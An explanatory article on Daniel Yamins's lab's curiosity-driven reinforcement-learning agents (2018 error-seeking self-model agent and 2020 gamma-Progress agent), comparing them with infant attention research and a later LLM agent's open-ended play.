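# Daniel Yamins's work on curiosity-driven agents that model their own errors

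## Infant play and curiosity as a reward

Most artificial agents learn from a task or score that a person sets, but curiosity-driven agents draw their rewards from their own experience. Daniel Yamins, who holds posts in psychology and computer science at Stanford University, co-led two projects that built such agents, modeled on infants at play. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated room with one or two solid shapes and had it look for events it could not yet predict. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for watching whatever it was getting better at predicting.

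Nick Haber and Damian Mrowca jointly led the first paper, with Stephanie Wang, Li Fei-Fei and Yamins as co-authors. Kuno Kim and Megumi Sano wrote the second with Haber, Yamins and Julian De Freitas of Harvard's psychology department. A note under its title credits Haber and Yamins equally. Yamins is listed last on both papers, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. *Playtime for Robots* (2018), a blog report from a Stanford research showcase, names him as principal investigator of the first project.

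Computer vision systems of the 2010s learned from millions of photographs that people had labelled. In a 2023 talk on related work, *A Fruitful Reciprocity*, Yamins objected that "there's just no way" a young creature receives that many labels. His group instead trained networks without labels, on video from head-mounted cameras that three infants wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The networks were trained on whatever the cameras recorded, but the infants had decided where to point the cameras, and the curiosity projects are about that decision.

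### What the authors claim about infants

Haber and colleagues treat play as a way of learning. On their account, an infant does something whose outcome it cannot fully predict, and seeing the outcome improves its predictions. What was new then becomes dull, so the infant moves on to something harder. They call this a "virtuous cycle" and borrow the phrase "scientists in the crib" from a book by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two co-authors. Through this cycle, the infant builds a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions.

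Kim and colleagues hypothesize that infants learn such good world models because some equally good procedure steers their attention towards whatever will teach them most. This is a much stronger claim than the observation that infants are choosy about what they attend to.

The idea that infants are choosy has solid support. Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity-based learning in infants*, review several examples. Sixteen-month-olds who could pick one of two new objects were better at imitating what an adult then did with the one they had picked. Twenty-month-olds asked a parent for help finding a hidden toy more often when they had not seen where it went. Twomey and Westermann also warn that researchers still understand active learning in infants poorly.

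### Two experiments with infants

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, measured what holds the attention of 7- and 8-month-olds. In their first experiment, 42 infants watched animations of a patterned box that repeatedly rose and fell. The chance that a toy was behind the box varied between animations, from 0 to 100 percent. Each animation ended once an eye-tracker detected that the infant had looked away for one second.

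The researchers measured an event's complexity using a statistical model of an ideal observer. The model starts with no preference among the outcomes, counts what has happened so far and gives each possible next event a probability p. The event's complexity is −log₂ p bits. If the toy has appeared ten times out of ten, the model gives an eleventh appearance a probability of 11/12, or a complexity of about 0.13 bits, and an empty space a probability of 1/12, or about 3.6 bits. Infants tended to look away at both extremes. They were most likely to keep watching when complexity was around 1.25 bits, which means the event had roughly a 42% chance of happening.

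This U-shaped curve was shallow in the first experiment. In a regression by Kidd and colleagues that allowed for how long the infant had already been watching, the rate of looking away rose by 5% for each unit of squared complexity (measured in standard deviations from the average), which was barely significant (p = 0.049). The result was clearer in a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, where the rate rose by 31%, or by 43% when the ideal observer also kept track of which toy had come just before.

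*How infant-directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration* cites a study by Addyman and Mareschal in which infants looked longer at more complex sequences, rather than preferring intermediate complexity. Kidd and colleagues do not claim that intermediate complexity is the only thing that guides infants' attention, and they leave open how the preference affects learning. They recorded where infants looked but did not test what the infants knew afterwards.

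In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (2015), Stahl and Feigenson tested how surprise affects learning and exploration in 110 infants aged 11 months. Some saw a toy do something impossible, such as pass through a wall or hang in the air without support. Others saw a nearly identical event in which the toy behaved normally. The infants who had seen the impossible event learned more effectively about the toy and explored it more when they were free to play.

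According to Smithsonian Magazine, infants banged the car that had seemed to go through a wall, and picked up and dropped the one that had seemed to float. Stahl called this "hypothesis testing". Psychologists still disagree about whether infants look longer at impossible events out of curiosity or because the scenes look different, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. Visual difference is a weaker explanation for the banging and dropping, since it gives an infant no reason to do one rather than the other.

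Still, the experimenters produced the surprises, and the infants only reacted to them. The result is therefore good evidence that surprise leads to exploration and learning, but weaker evidence that infants seek out surprises, as the 2018 agent does.

### Built-in knowledge as the alternative

An infant can only find a floating car surprising if it already expects cars to fall. To explain such expectations, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue in *Core knowledge* that human thought rests on four ancient systems for representing objects, actions, number and space, and perhaps a fifth for social partners. Each system is specialised for its own domain, so on this view an infant does not learn what an object is through a general-purpose learning method.

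Yamins's group names the view that infants have built-in systems as the main alternative to its own. In *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a short companion to the 2018 paper, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) grant that such systems would give an infant a basis for judging which actions are interesting. They then propose a "related but alternative idea", that curiosity could itself drive the development of the world model. Their agent's networks therefore start from random values, and they stress that the agent comes to attend to objects without a built-in concept of them.

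The two ideas fit together well as accounts of how learning proceeds. Core systems could supply an infant's first predictions, and curiosity could lead the infant to explore where those predictions fail. Stahl interprets her results this way. In a Johns Hopkins news release by Jill Rosen, she describes infants as equipped with core knowledge that they use "to empower new learning".

The disagreement is about what infants start with. Carey and Spelke wrote *Science and Core Knowledge* in reply to Gopnik, whose phrase the 2018 paper borrows. They accept that studies of science and child development can inform each other, but hold that infants begin with several distinct core systems. Stahl and Feigenson's experiment cannot settle this, because an 11-month-old has had most of a year to learn that things fall.

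Yamins's group also builds some abilities into its agents. Kim and colleagues designed attention to objects, and the persistence of objects that have gone out of view, into their agent's networks, but left a preference for animate things to emerge by itself. In his 2023 talk, Yamins offered what he called a crude division of labour, in which evolution selects the network's architecture and experience sets the strengths of its connections. He also credited Spelke with inspiring his work on how people predict the motion of objects. The two camps therefore differ mainly over how much has to be there at birth. A simulated agent can show at most that a given ability could be learned, not that infants do learn it.

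### Reinforcement learning and intrinsic reward

Turning the authors' idea into a working program takes a few terms from machine learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected total of future rewards goes up, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones:

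J(π) = E[r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over possible outcomes, and β is a number below 1 that sets how much less each later reward counts.

In a video game the reward can be the score, but an infant on a rug has no score, and neither does an agent alone in a room. Such an agent can use an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own experience or predictions. For the agents here, the reward comes from the world model, a neural network. After each prediction, the program compares what the network predicted with what happened, and the size of the mismatch is the loss. If the network predicted that a ball would stop at the wall and it rolled a metre to the left, the loss is high. Training changes the network to lower the loss. The policy determines which examples the network receives next, so a good policy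 provides useful ones.

The idea of rewarding an agent for learning predates modern deep networks. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber reviewed two decades of his work on it in 2010. Haber and colleagues summarise the theory as saying that an agent should maximise its learning by choosing actions that lead to states that are "novel but predictable". In work from 2007 onwards, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues likewise rewarded change in an agent's ability to predict, and saw quite lifelike behaviour emerge from this simple reward. These methods were difficult to scale because, as Kim and colleagues note, they needed quantities that are hard to estimate when an agent has a large, continuous range of possible actions.

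Deepak Pathak and colleagues used a simpler method in 2017, rewarding the prediction error itself. A Wall Street Journal piece quoted in *Playtime for Robots* describes their game-playing program as "rewarded for being wrong". As a safeguard, their agent first learned to work out which action it had taken from the views before and after, and then predicted the visual features that had proved useful for this instead of raw images. This should mostly exclude movement unrelated to the agent's actions.

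The 2018 agent follows Pathak in rewarding error, and adds a self-model, a second network that forecasts how large the error will be. The paper's method does not fully match its motivation, because the introduction draws on Schmidhuber's theory about learning, while the agent is rewarded for being wrong. The paper describes its mechanism as perhaps the simplest available. Kim and colleagues returned to rewarding improvement, with a measure they named γ-Progress.

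### Error, improvement and the white-noise problem

Adversarial curiosity rewards the agent for error, using the world model's current loss, L. A reward for learning progress uses the drop in L over recent training, L(old model) − L(new model). The first reward is a fair substitute for the second when a large error now means a large improvement later. Kim and colleagues give two conditions for this: the world model must be able to learn what it is looking at, and it must improve steadily without needing easier lessons first.

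A coin toss breaks the first condition. The best possible predictor gives heads a probability of one half, so its loss is one bit on every toss. An agent rewarded for error receives that bit each time and has no reason to stop watching. This tendency of error-seeking agents to fixate on unpredictable events is called the white-noise problem. An agent rewarded for progress receives a reward only while its predictor is settling on one half, apart from chance fluctuations.

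An agent's error can persist even when events are not random. Haber and colleagues give the example of an agent that presses an object straight into the floor and then has to work out from the images how hard it pushed. The object stays put whatever the force, so the images do not show how hard the agent pushed, and the error never goes away.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an infant in a parent's arms on a playground bench. A ball lies still, a merry-go-round turns, leaves rustle, and the parent smiles and plays peekaboo. In their story the infant soon tires of the ball and then of the merry-go-round, enjoys the leaves for a while, and settles on the parent, whose expressions are complicated but follow rules and respond to what the infant does. The two rewards would treat the scene differently:

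| What the infant watches | World model's loss | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still ball | Near zero almost at once | Almost none | Almost none |
| Merry-go-round | Falls quickly | Short-lived | Short-lived |
| Rustling leaves | Stays high | High, without end | Little or none |
| Parent playing peekaboo | Starts high, falls slowly | High, then fading | Lasts while there is more to learn |

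With a reward for error, the agent ends up staring at the leaves.

The playground is an invented scene, though, and the infant experiments only partly match it. The infants in Kidd and colleagues' study looked away from the most surprising events, which counts against a reward for error alone. But the result doesn't specifically support a reward for learning progress either. A toy that appears at random half the time carries about one bit of information at every showing, close to the level that held infants' attention best, even though an infant who has learned the odds has nothing more to learn from it. The regression also included the ideal observer's remaining uncertainty about the odds, which is closer to a measure of how much was left to learn. This uncertainty had no significant effect on when infants looked away. Stahl and Feigenson's floating car doesn't separate the two rewards,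 because it produces a large error and also gives an infant who thinks the world works differently a great deal to learn.

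## The 2018 agent: a world model and a network that predicts its errors

Haber and colleagues tested a reward for error with an agent in a simulated square room, 10 metres on a side, with a fixed floor and walls and one or two loose objects. The objects come from a set of 16 blue spheres, cubes, cones and cylinders, which vary in their proportions but have equal mass. A physics engine moves them according to Newton's laws.

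The agent is a sphere with a forward-facing camera. It can move forwards or backwards and turn on the spot. It has no arms, but it can push and twist any object in view and within 2 metres, which is why Yamins's NeuroAI Lab calls it a "telekinetic magician" baby. An action is a list of numbers between −1 and 1. Two control the agent's movement, and each object adds six more, three for force and three for torque (twisting force), so an action has 8 numbers with one object in the room and 14 with two. When no object is in range, the force and torque numbers have no effect.

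An agent that picks these numbers at random rarely gets near an object. The lab estimates that interesting interactions make up about 1% of the agent's experience, and the rest is the view shifting as it moves. A world model trained on that experience learns mostly about turning and very little about objects such as cones.

### One cycle of prediction and choice

In each cycle, the world model makes a prediction, the program records the loss on that prediction, and the self-model learns to forecast that loss. The self-model takes the last two camera images and a possible next action, and estimates the world model's loss at each of the next T steps.

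The program sorts losses into classes using fixed cut-offs, and the self-model predicts the probability of each class rather than the exact loss. The main one-object agent had a single cut-off, at 0.28, so its self-model only had to predict whether the loss would be above or below that value. An action's score, σ, is the sum of the expected classes over the next T steps. With one cut-off, σ is the expected number of those steps with a loss above 0.28.

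To choose an action, the agent draws 1,000 candidates at random, scores each one with the self-model, and picks one with probability proportional to exp(βσ), where σ is the score and β controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If there were only three candidates, with scores of 1, 2 and 4, and β were 1, their weights would be e¹ ≈ 2.7, e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6, so the agent would choose them about 4%, 11% and 84% of the time. With β = 2, it would choose the third about 98% of the time.

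The agent then carries out the action and stores the images, the action and the new loss in a memory of the last 250 steps. Both networks train on samples from this memory. Once the world model gets good at some kind of event, the self-model should start to forecast a low loss for it, and the agent should turn to something else.

This policy is cruder than the reinforcement learning described earlier. It doesn't discount future losses, so a high loss 40 steps away counts as much as one on the next step, and it ignores losses beyond T. Later losses also depend on what the agent does in the meantime, so the self-model has to learn how the agent tends to act as well as where the world model predicts poorly. In their companion paper, Haber and colleagues explain that they chose a naive method to keep the focus on the learning signal.

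### Working out the action from the images

The main agent's world model does inverse dynamics prediction. Given the images from before and after an action, along with the actions on either side, it predicts the missing action. If a cone slid left between the two images, the network should predict a push to the left. For each number in the action, it predicts whether the value is below −0.1, above 0.1, or in between. Predicting the next camera image would be the most natural task for a world model, but predicting every pixel was still very hard in 2018.

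Pressing a cube into the floor, as in the earlier example, makes this task impossible because the images are the same whether the agent pushes or not. The network can at best give each answer the right probability, so its error persists, and an agent that seeks error has a reason to keep pressing. This is a form of the white-noise problem, even though the room's physics is deterministic.

Haber and colleagues also tried latent-space forward prediction, Pathak's method of predicting learned features of the next view instead of the raw image. This should help with the cube, since it is easy to predict that it will stay where it is, but they report that they had not found an entirely effective solution. Their conference poster lists "curiosity towards the novel but learnable" among the next steps.

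### From its own motion to two objects

Early in training, the world model learns to recognise the agent's own movements from the way the view shifts, and its loss drops, then rises again. By the time it rises, the self-model has learned which actions lead to high losses, and the agent has begun to approach the object and keep it in view. A push on a tumbling cone is much harder to infer than a turn on the spot. By the end, the agent has an object in play about 60% of the time.

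With two objects in the room, a third stage followed. The loss rose again as the agent gathered the objects and played with both at once, and its average distance from them fell to about 2 metres, the limit of its reach. This stage appeared only with inverse dynamics and a long horizon, T = 40. An agent with T = 5 never reached it, and neither did the latent-space agent with T = 40. In the companion paper, Haber and colleagues found that T = 20 was also too short. The agent probably needs many steps to fetch a second object before the loss rises, so a short forecast misses the increase.

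The self-model's predictions also show how the agent navigates. Haber and colleagues mapped them for 12 consecutive steps of one run. When nothing was in view, the self-model predicted a higher loss for turning around to look. When an object was far away, it predicted a higher loss for approaching it, and when the object was close, it predicted a higher loss for turning to keep it in view.

The early stages also appeared in a smaller room. Halving the room's length and width and the agent's top speed made the one-object milestones arrive about four times as fast. When each of the 16 shapes was the only object in its room, the amount of play developed similarly for most shapes but inconsistently for others.

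These results only partly fit the "virtuous cycle" in which new things become dull. The agent's own motion becomes dull and the agent moves on, but objects stay interesting throughout the main experiment, where the loss rises and stays high. In the smaller room, the loss eventually dipped. Yamins and his colleagues suspect it would also have dipped in the main experiment, but they lacked the computing power to run it long enough.

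### What the world model gained

The main comparison is with an agent that had the same kind of world model but acted at random. The table also includes the latent-space agent and a curious agent whose image encoder, the part of the world model that processes camera images, kept its random starting values throughout.

| Measure | Random policy | Curious, inverse dynamics | Curious, latent-space | Curious, frozen encoder |
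|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object frequency | 0.40% | 61.1% | 12.8% | 47.9% |
| Forward motion accuracy, easy test | 96.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 56.0% |
| Force accuracy, hard test | 42.1% | 51.1% | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| Torque accuracy, hard test | 41.3% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 32.1% |
| Error in locating an object (pixels) | 5.94 | 4.36 | 5.94 | 10.14 |
| Object recognition | 12.3% | 28.5% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
| Object recognition, two-object training | 16.1% | 39.7% | 21.1% | not reported |

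The easy test consists mostly of the agent's own movements, and the hard test has objects present. The curious agent spent about 150 times as much time with objects as the random agent, but its accuracy was only 9 points higher on forces and 2 points higher on torques. Impossible cases like the cube on the floor may partly explain these small gains. The extra time with objects barely reduced the curious agent's accuracy on its own motion.

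The gains in recognition are larger. Haber and colleagues measured recognition by training a linear classifier to name the shape from the world model's features. With 16 shapes, guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The curious agent's features gave 28.5% accuracy after one-object training and 39.7% after two-object training, 16 and 24 points better than the random policy under the same conditions. The NeuroAI Lab's project page compares 39.7% with 12.3%, a gap of 27 points, but the first figure is for a curious agent trained with two objects and the second is for a random one trained with one.

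The recognition results are good evidence that a world model learns better visual features when the agent spends time near objects, but weaker evidence for using curiosity to get it there. A hand-written rule to drive towards anything blue would also have produced many images of objects, and the paper reports no comparison with such a rule.

### How much of the play emerged

Haber and colleagues write that the agent comes to attend to objects and interact with them "without having any of these concepts built in". But in the supplement they describe the self-model's cut-off of 0.28 as "tuned for object attention", which complicates that claim.

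According to the paper, the exact cut-off seems to matter little, because it only has to fall between two levels of loss. Between roughly the 10,000th and 30,000th training steps, a world model trained with a random policy has a low loss on nearly all of the agent's own movements and a higher loss on nearly all object play.

That fairly answers the worry that the result depends on one lucky number. But the position of the gap strongly affects what the agent is rewarded for. If nearly all object play is above the cut-off and nearly everything else is below it, counting the steps above the cut-off is close to counting the steps spent playing with objects. The researchers had to know which events were object play to put the cut-off there. The two-object agent had further cut-offs at 0.44 and 0.59. Without them, play with one object and play with two might have scored about the same, leaving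 the agent little reason to fetch the second.

The room was also arranged so that objects were the only interesting thing in it. The floor and walls never change, so once the agent can predict its own motion, its only remaining errors involve objects. In the object-frequency figures, "play" means only that an object is in view and within 2 metres. Practically every action includes some force, so an object in range will get pushed, which makes this definition less lenient than it sounds. But it can't distinguish an agent that tries different pushes from one that keeps pressing against a cube.

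According to the paper, an agent masters its own motion, finds it boring and moves on to objects. The agent with the frozen encoder went to objects without mastering its own motion. It had objects in play 47.9% of the time, although its world model identified the agent's forward movements only 56% of the time on the easy test. A large error was enough to attract it, whether or not its world model was learning much from the experience.

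The agent learned to get to the objects without being told where they were or how to reach them. It had to learn from raw images that turning round, driving forwards and keeping a blue patch in view would lead to high losses many steps later. That is a real achievement for a network that started from random values. The agent's preference for objects, however, owes more to the design of the room and the cut-offs.

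### The reviewers' doubts

The three NeurIPS reviewers of Haber and colleagues' paper disagreed about how much it had shown. One called the findings "fascinating", particularly the agent's shift in focus from its own motion to objects, and expected them to matter to developmental psychologists. Another, who said they had limited expertise in deep learning, could not tell whether the agent did well compared with other approaches or only compared with versions of itself with parts removed. This reviewer also wanted a closer connection between the psychology in the introduction and the design of the agent.

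The third reviewer considered the method ultimately another approach to exploration, and could not tell how many runs each result was based on, what the shaded areas on the graphs represented, or what the accuracies in the main table were computed on. Without the number of runs, readers can't rule out chance as the explanation for a gap as small as the one for torque. The reviewer also asked about rooms with more objects, since the experiments used at most two and each extra object adds six numbers to the action.

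The proceedings page includes the reviews but not the authors' reply, so it is unknown how they answered the questions about the number of runs and fuller rooms. The reviewer who had asked about other approaches wrote afterwards that the reply gave "some reassurance that the baselines are 'serious'", and praised the decision to expand the links to developmental psychology. *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation* (2023) later made a direct comparison with people's ratings of interest, which the world model's error matched better than the other rewards tested.

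*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) later made the missing comparison with other methods, though in different environments. It tested 24 intrinsic rewards in one system, measuring how useful the resulting world models were for new tasks. Rewards based on curiosity did best overall. Plain prediction error did especially well in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting. With many rewards of other kinds, the exploration phase there gave no benefit. So the simple reward of 2018 still performs well against more elaborate ones in some settings, despite the white-noise problem.

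### What "self-aware" means

The title of the 2018 paper calls the agents self-aware, and Haber and colleagues describe the self-model as "representing the agent's awareness of its own internal state". In the companion paper, they call the corresponding network a "loss model", which is a better description because the network forecasts another network's errors.

The self-model makes even this forecast indirectly, without access to the world model's internal workings. It receives two images and a possible action, and learns from experience which kinds of scenes and actions tend to go with high losses. A weather forecaster who has noticed that a colleague is usually wrong about fog has the same sort of knowledge. This knowledge is useful, and people do something similar when they realise they don't know how a gadget works, but it covers only the size of the agent's coming errors.

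*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises technical terms whose everyday meaning brings in "connotations without the need to argue for them", and gives "curiosity" as an example. "Self-aware" is a clearer case, because the everyday word suggests consciousness and the paper on the 2018 agent offers no evidence about that.

Some theories do connect consciousness with self-monitoring. According to higher-order thought theory, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains it, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Critics ask whether this second representation has to be conscious too. A conscious one would need a third, and so on without end, but it is hard to see how an unconscious one could make another state conscious. A forecast of prediction error also may not be the right kind of representation, since it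 is about how badly the world model will do, not what state the model is in.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) gives an example of a test for self-monitoring. The experimenters disable the agent's self-model, a summary of its internal states, to see whether the agent's judgements of its own confidence get worse while its performance on the task stays the same. Haber and colleagues compared exploration and learning, and did not test for anything like this.

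### An agent with no curiosity reward

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, used a much richer definition of play than time spent within 2 metres of a cone. They gave a body on a simulated island to a coding assistant built on a large language model, and left it there for thirty hours with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no task or score. They called the agent Eko and ran thirteen copies on Claude Opus 4.7.

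Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play drawn from classic writing on the subject: rules the player invents, activities that recur with variations, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake. They found all four. One agent hopped around a ring of eight cubes, following its own rule that it must not touch the ground. Another used the ring as a basketball hoop and, after losing it in the sea, built a stone heart as a memorial. The researchers do not claim that Eko enjoyed any of this.

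The 2018 agent would have trouble meeting this standard. It returns to objects repeatedly, but Haber and colleagues did not measure whether it varied its pushes playfully, and nothing in its design would let it invent a rule or pretend that a cone is something else. Cloos and colleagues also contrast Eko, which received no engineered signal to define progress, with curiosity rewards in general, which still rely on one, such as prediction error.

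Nobody prompted Eko to play, but its instructions described it as "naturally curious" and easily bored, and whenever it stopped, an automatic message told it to carry on doing whatever it wanted. Five agents without the description took up about as wide a range of activities, so the description can't explain much of the result. The choice of language model mattered more. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things.

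Eko's language model had also learned from a vast amount of human writing before Eko reached the island. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents learned new things about an unfamiliar world. Given an hour to put objects on the island's highest point, experienced agents placed an average of 10.3, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. That is convincing evidence of learning, but basketball and memorials are human ideas, and Eko almost certainly got them from people. The 2018 agent had no such source, so although its play is far poorer, it is more useful for studying what curiosity can produce from scratch.

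## The 2020 agent: a reward for learning progress

The 2018 room contained nothing that moved at random, so an agent that sought error had little to get stuck on apart from objects it pressed into the floor. Kim and colleagues built a second room with randomness and changed the reward from how badly the world model predicts to how much its predictions have improved. Their agent has no self-model, and its policy network learns directly which movements bring more reward.

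### A room of moving spheres

The agent stands at the centre of the room and can only turn. At each step it turns left or right by 12°, 24°, 48° or 96°, or stays still, for a total of nine possible actions. Each quarter of the room holds a few ordinary objects, such as a teddy bear or a surfboard, and one or two spheres that follow a fixed program. The agent can see the action in only one quarter at a time. The spheres have no faces or markings and can be told apart only by their motion.

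Three of the programs imitate inanimate things. A static sphere never moves, a periodic one goes back and forth between two points, and a noise sphere keeps setting off in new random directions. The other four imitate living things, and Kim and colleagues call them animate:

- **Reaching:** a sphere visits the objects in its quarter one after another. The objects change places from time to time, so predicting its path requires knowing where they are.
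- **Chasing:** one sphere pursues another, which escapes to a new spot when it gets too close to the edge.
- **Peekaboo:** a sphere hides behind an object when the agent looks at it, peeks out if the agent keeps looking, and comes back out once the agent looks away.
- **Mimicry:** one sphere moves at random, and a second mirrors its path after a delay.

Each animate program has a predictable version and one with some added randomness, which makes eight in total. The four quarters of the Mixture world contain a static, a periodic, a noise and an animate program. The Noise world has three noise spheres and one animate program.

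The world model receives the recent positions of the spheres and predicts where they will go next. Its loss grows with the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the spheres in view and with mistakes about which spheres will be in view.

### From the ideal reward to γ-Progress

An ideal reward would track how well the world model predicts everything in the room that it could learn. Let L(θ) be its average loss on all of that, where θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If an action brings in new data, and training on the data changes the weights from θ to θ′, the ideal reward is the drop in loss:

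r = L(θ) − L(θ′)

These drops add up to the total improvement. If the loss falls from 10 to 7 and then to 3, the rewards are 3 and 4, which add up to the total drop of 7. An agent that maximizes this reward therefore ends up with the best world model.

No agent can compute this reward in practice. Testing the world model on everything after each step would take far too long, and an agent that has just arrived in a room doesn't know what there is to learn. Kim and colleagues make two substitutions. Their agent measures the drop only on the data it has just collected, and it measures progress that the model has already made, on the assumption that whatever has been improving will continue to improve. The reward becomes

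r = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

with both losses measured on the same observations. Kim and colleagues expect this reward to favour things that are hard but learnable, like the parent in their playground story, but they offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

Choosing the old model is difficult. An earlier method, δ-Progress, uses the weights from δ updates ago. If δ is too small, the two models are almost identical, and the agent may abandon something difficult before starting to learn it. If δ is too large, the reward overestimates how much is left to learn. A large δ also takes a lot of memory, because the program has to store every version between the old model and the current one. Kim and colleagues found anything above δ = 3 impractical and used δ = 1 in their experiments.

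Their own measure, γ-Progress, needs only one extra network, which slowly follows the current one. After each update of the world model, the program also updates the old model:

θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new, with γ = 0.9995

If a particular weight is 0.5 in the old model and 0.7 in the new one, an update moves the old model's weight to 0.5001. The old model is therefore an average of all past versions of the new model, with recent versions counting for more. Each update multiplies a past version's share of the average by 0.9995, so the share halves in about 1,390 updates. The world model makes ten updates for every 40 steps the agent takes, so this takes roughly 5,500 steps. To look back as far, δ-Progress would have to store more than a thousand networks.

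Kim and colleagues got similar results with any value of γ from 0.9995 to 0.9999, although the halving time is five times as long at the upper end. The drawback of a long memory is that the old model catches up slowly, so the agent continues to receive some reward for things it has already mastered.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has been training in the Mixture world for a while, and its two models have the following losses on each program. The numbers are invented.

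| Program | Loss of old model | Loss of new model | Reward for error | γ-Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Periodic | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Noise | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Peekaboo | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

An agent with adversarial curiosity looks at the noise sphere, which has the highest current loss, while an agent with γ-Progress looks at peekaboo, where the loss has fallen furthest. Later, the two losses for peekaboo might be 0.6 and 0.5. The γ-Progress agent would then receive a reward of only 0.1 for watching peekaboo, so it would have little reason to stay. The agent with adversarial curiosity would still be watching noise.

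### Results in the two worlds

Kim and colleagues compared γ-Progress with four other rewards, including random network distillation (RND) and disagreement, and with an agent that turned at random. RND rewards novelty. A predictor network learns to match the output of a fixed random network, and the agent gets a reward where the match is poor, usually in places it has seldom visited. Disagreement rewards the agent when several world models, three in this experiment, make different predictions.

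Performance is the inverse of the world model's final loss, relative to random gaze, so a score of 2 means half the loss obtained with random gaze. The tests leave out the noise spheres, which offer almost nothing to learn. "Indifference" means that the agent divided its attention between animate and inanimate spheres much as random gaze would, and "noise fixation" means that it looked at noise clearly more than it would have with random gaze.

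| Reward | Performance, Mixture world | Performance, Noise world | Indifference | Noise fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-Progress | 2.2 | 2.46 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Adversarial curiosity | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In both worlds, agents that sought error did worse than agents that looked around at random. RND was drawn to noise because a randomly moving sphere visits the widest range of positions and so stays novel for longest. Disagreement had a similar problem because its three models never converged on one prediction for the noise spheres.

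The averages for γ-Progress have large standard errors, 3.57 in the Mixture world and 5.29 in the Noise world, so a few programs with very large gains probably raise the averages a lot. But the advantage was consistent across programs, as γ-Progress had the best final performance on all eight animate programs in the Noise world and on six of them in the Mixture world.

The γ-Progress agent also typically lost interest in the animate spheres as its predictions became accurate, after turning to them early and watching them heavily for a while. Haber and colleagues described this "virtuous cycle" in 2018, but it is clearer here than in their main experiment, where the agent stayed interested in objects to the end.

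The comparison with δ-Progress mostly shows that using a much older model as the reference works better than using a very recent one, because with δ = 1 the old model is only one update behind and hardly differs from the new one. An agent could also use an older model without γ-Progress by saving one copy of the network and replacing it every few thousand updates, which would take little memory. Kim and colleagues did not report a test of this method.

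These results are strong evidence against the 2018 reward in a room with random motion. They don't test the 2018 self-model, because none of the agents had one. The world models also had different tasks. The main network in 2018 inferred the agent's own action from images, which a sphere wandering in the background would not make much harder, while the 2020 network had to predict the sphere's movement.

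### What the agent was given

The 2020 agent received the positions of the visible spheres and objects as numbers, whereas the 2018 agent had to learn from camera images. Kim and colleagues made this change to focus on how the agent chooses where to look, and they name learning from images as an important next step. They also specified in advance which spheres interact, so the program did not have to learn that the chaser and the runner do.

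The error bars on the performance graphs cover only the best five of ten runs. Leaving out the worst half hides failures and makes any method whose results vary a lot from run to run look better than it is. The differences in the Noise world are large enough that this probably doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the size of the advantage hard to trust.

Kim and colleagues conclude that γ-Progress leads the agent to discover "a simple form of animate attention" that they had not built in. In a regression over 371 runs, the choice of reward strongly affected how the agent divided its time between animate and noise spheres. Compared with random gaze, γ-Progress raised the ratio of animate to noise by 2.24, and adversarial curiosity lowered it by 0.79.

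The experiment cannot show whether the agent attends to animacy or simply prefers motion that is hard but learnable, because only the animate programs moved that way. The inanimate spheres were all either very easy or impossible to predict. Adding an inanimate object with complicated motion, such as a swinging double pendulum, would have helped to tell the two apart, and γ-Progress would very likely have drawn the agent to that as well. The experiment does show that an agent can come to favour lifelike motion without a special mechanism for it, at least in a room where lifelike motion is the best thing to learn from.

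### Separate predictors and theory of mind

The world model is a set of smaller networks, one for each sphere or interacting group. For example, one network predicts the chaser and the runner together, and another predicts the periodic sphere. Kim and colleagues first tried a single network that predicted everything at once, but it did not work.

They later compared the two designs on fixed sets of recorded data, so that the agent's choices about where to look could not affect the result. They left out peekaboo, which depends on those choices. The separate networks did significantly better, probably because a single network picks up accidental patterns. If the runner happens to turn left a few times just as the periodic sphere reaches the end of its path, a joint network may learn to predict a left turn from the sphere's position, but a network that receives only the chaser and the runner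 cannot.

Kim and colleagues connect this design to theory of mind, the ability to predict what other people will do by working out their beliefs, desires and goals. Theory of mind usually involves a separate model of each person. They suggest that one of its functions may be to distinguish the causes of different people's behaviour when an observer can see only part of what is happening. They call the connection "at best partial" because their networks do not represent beliefs, let alone beliefs about beliefs.

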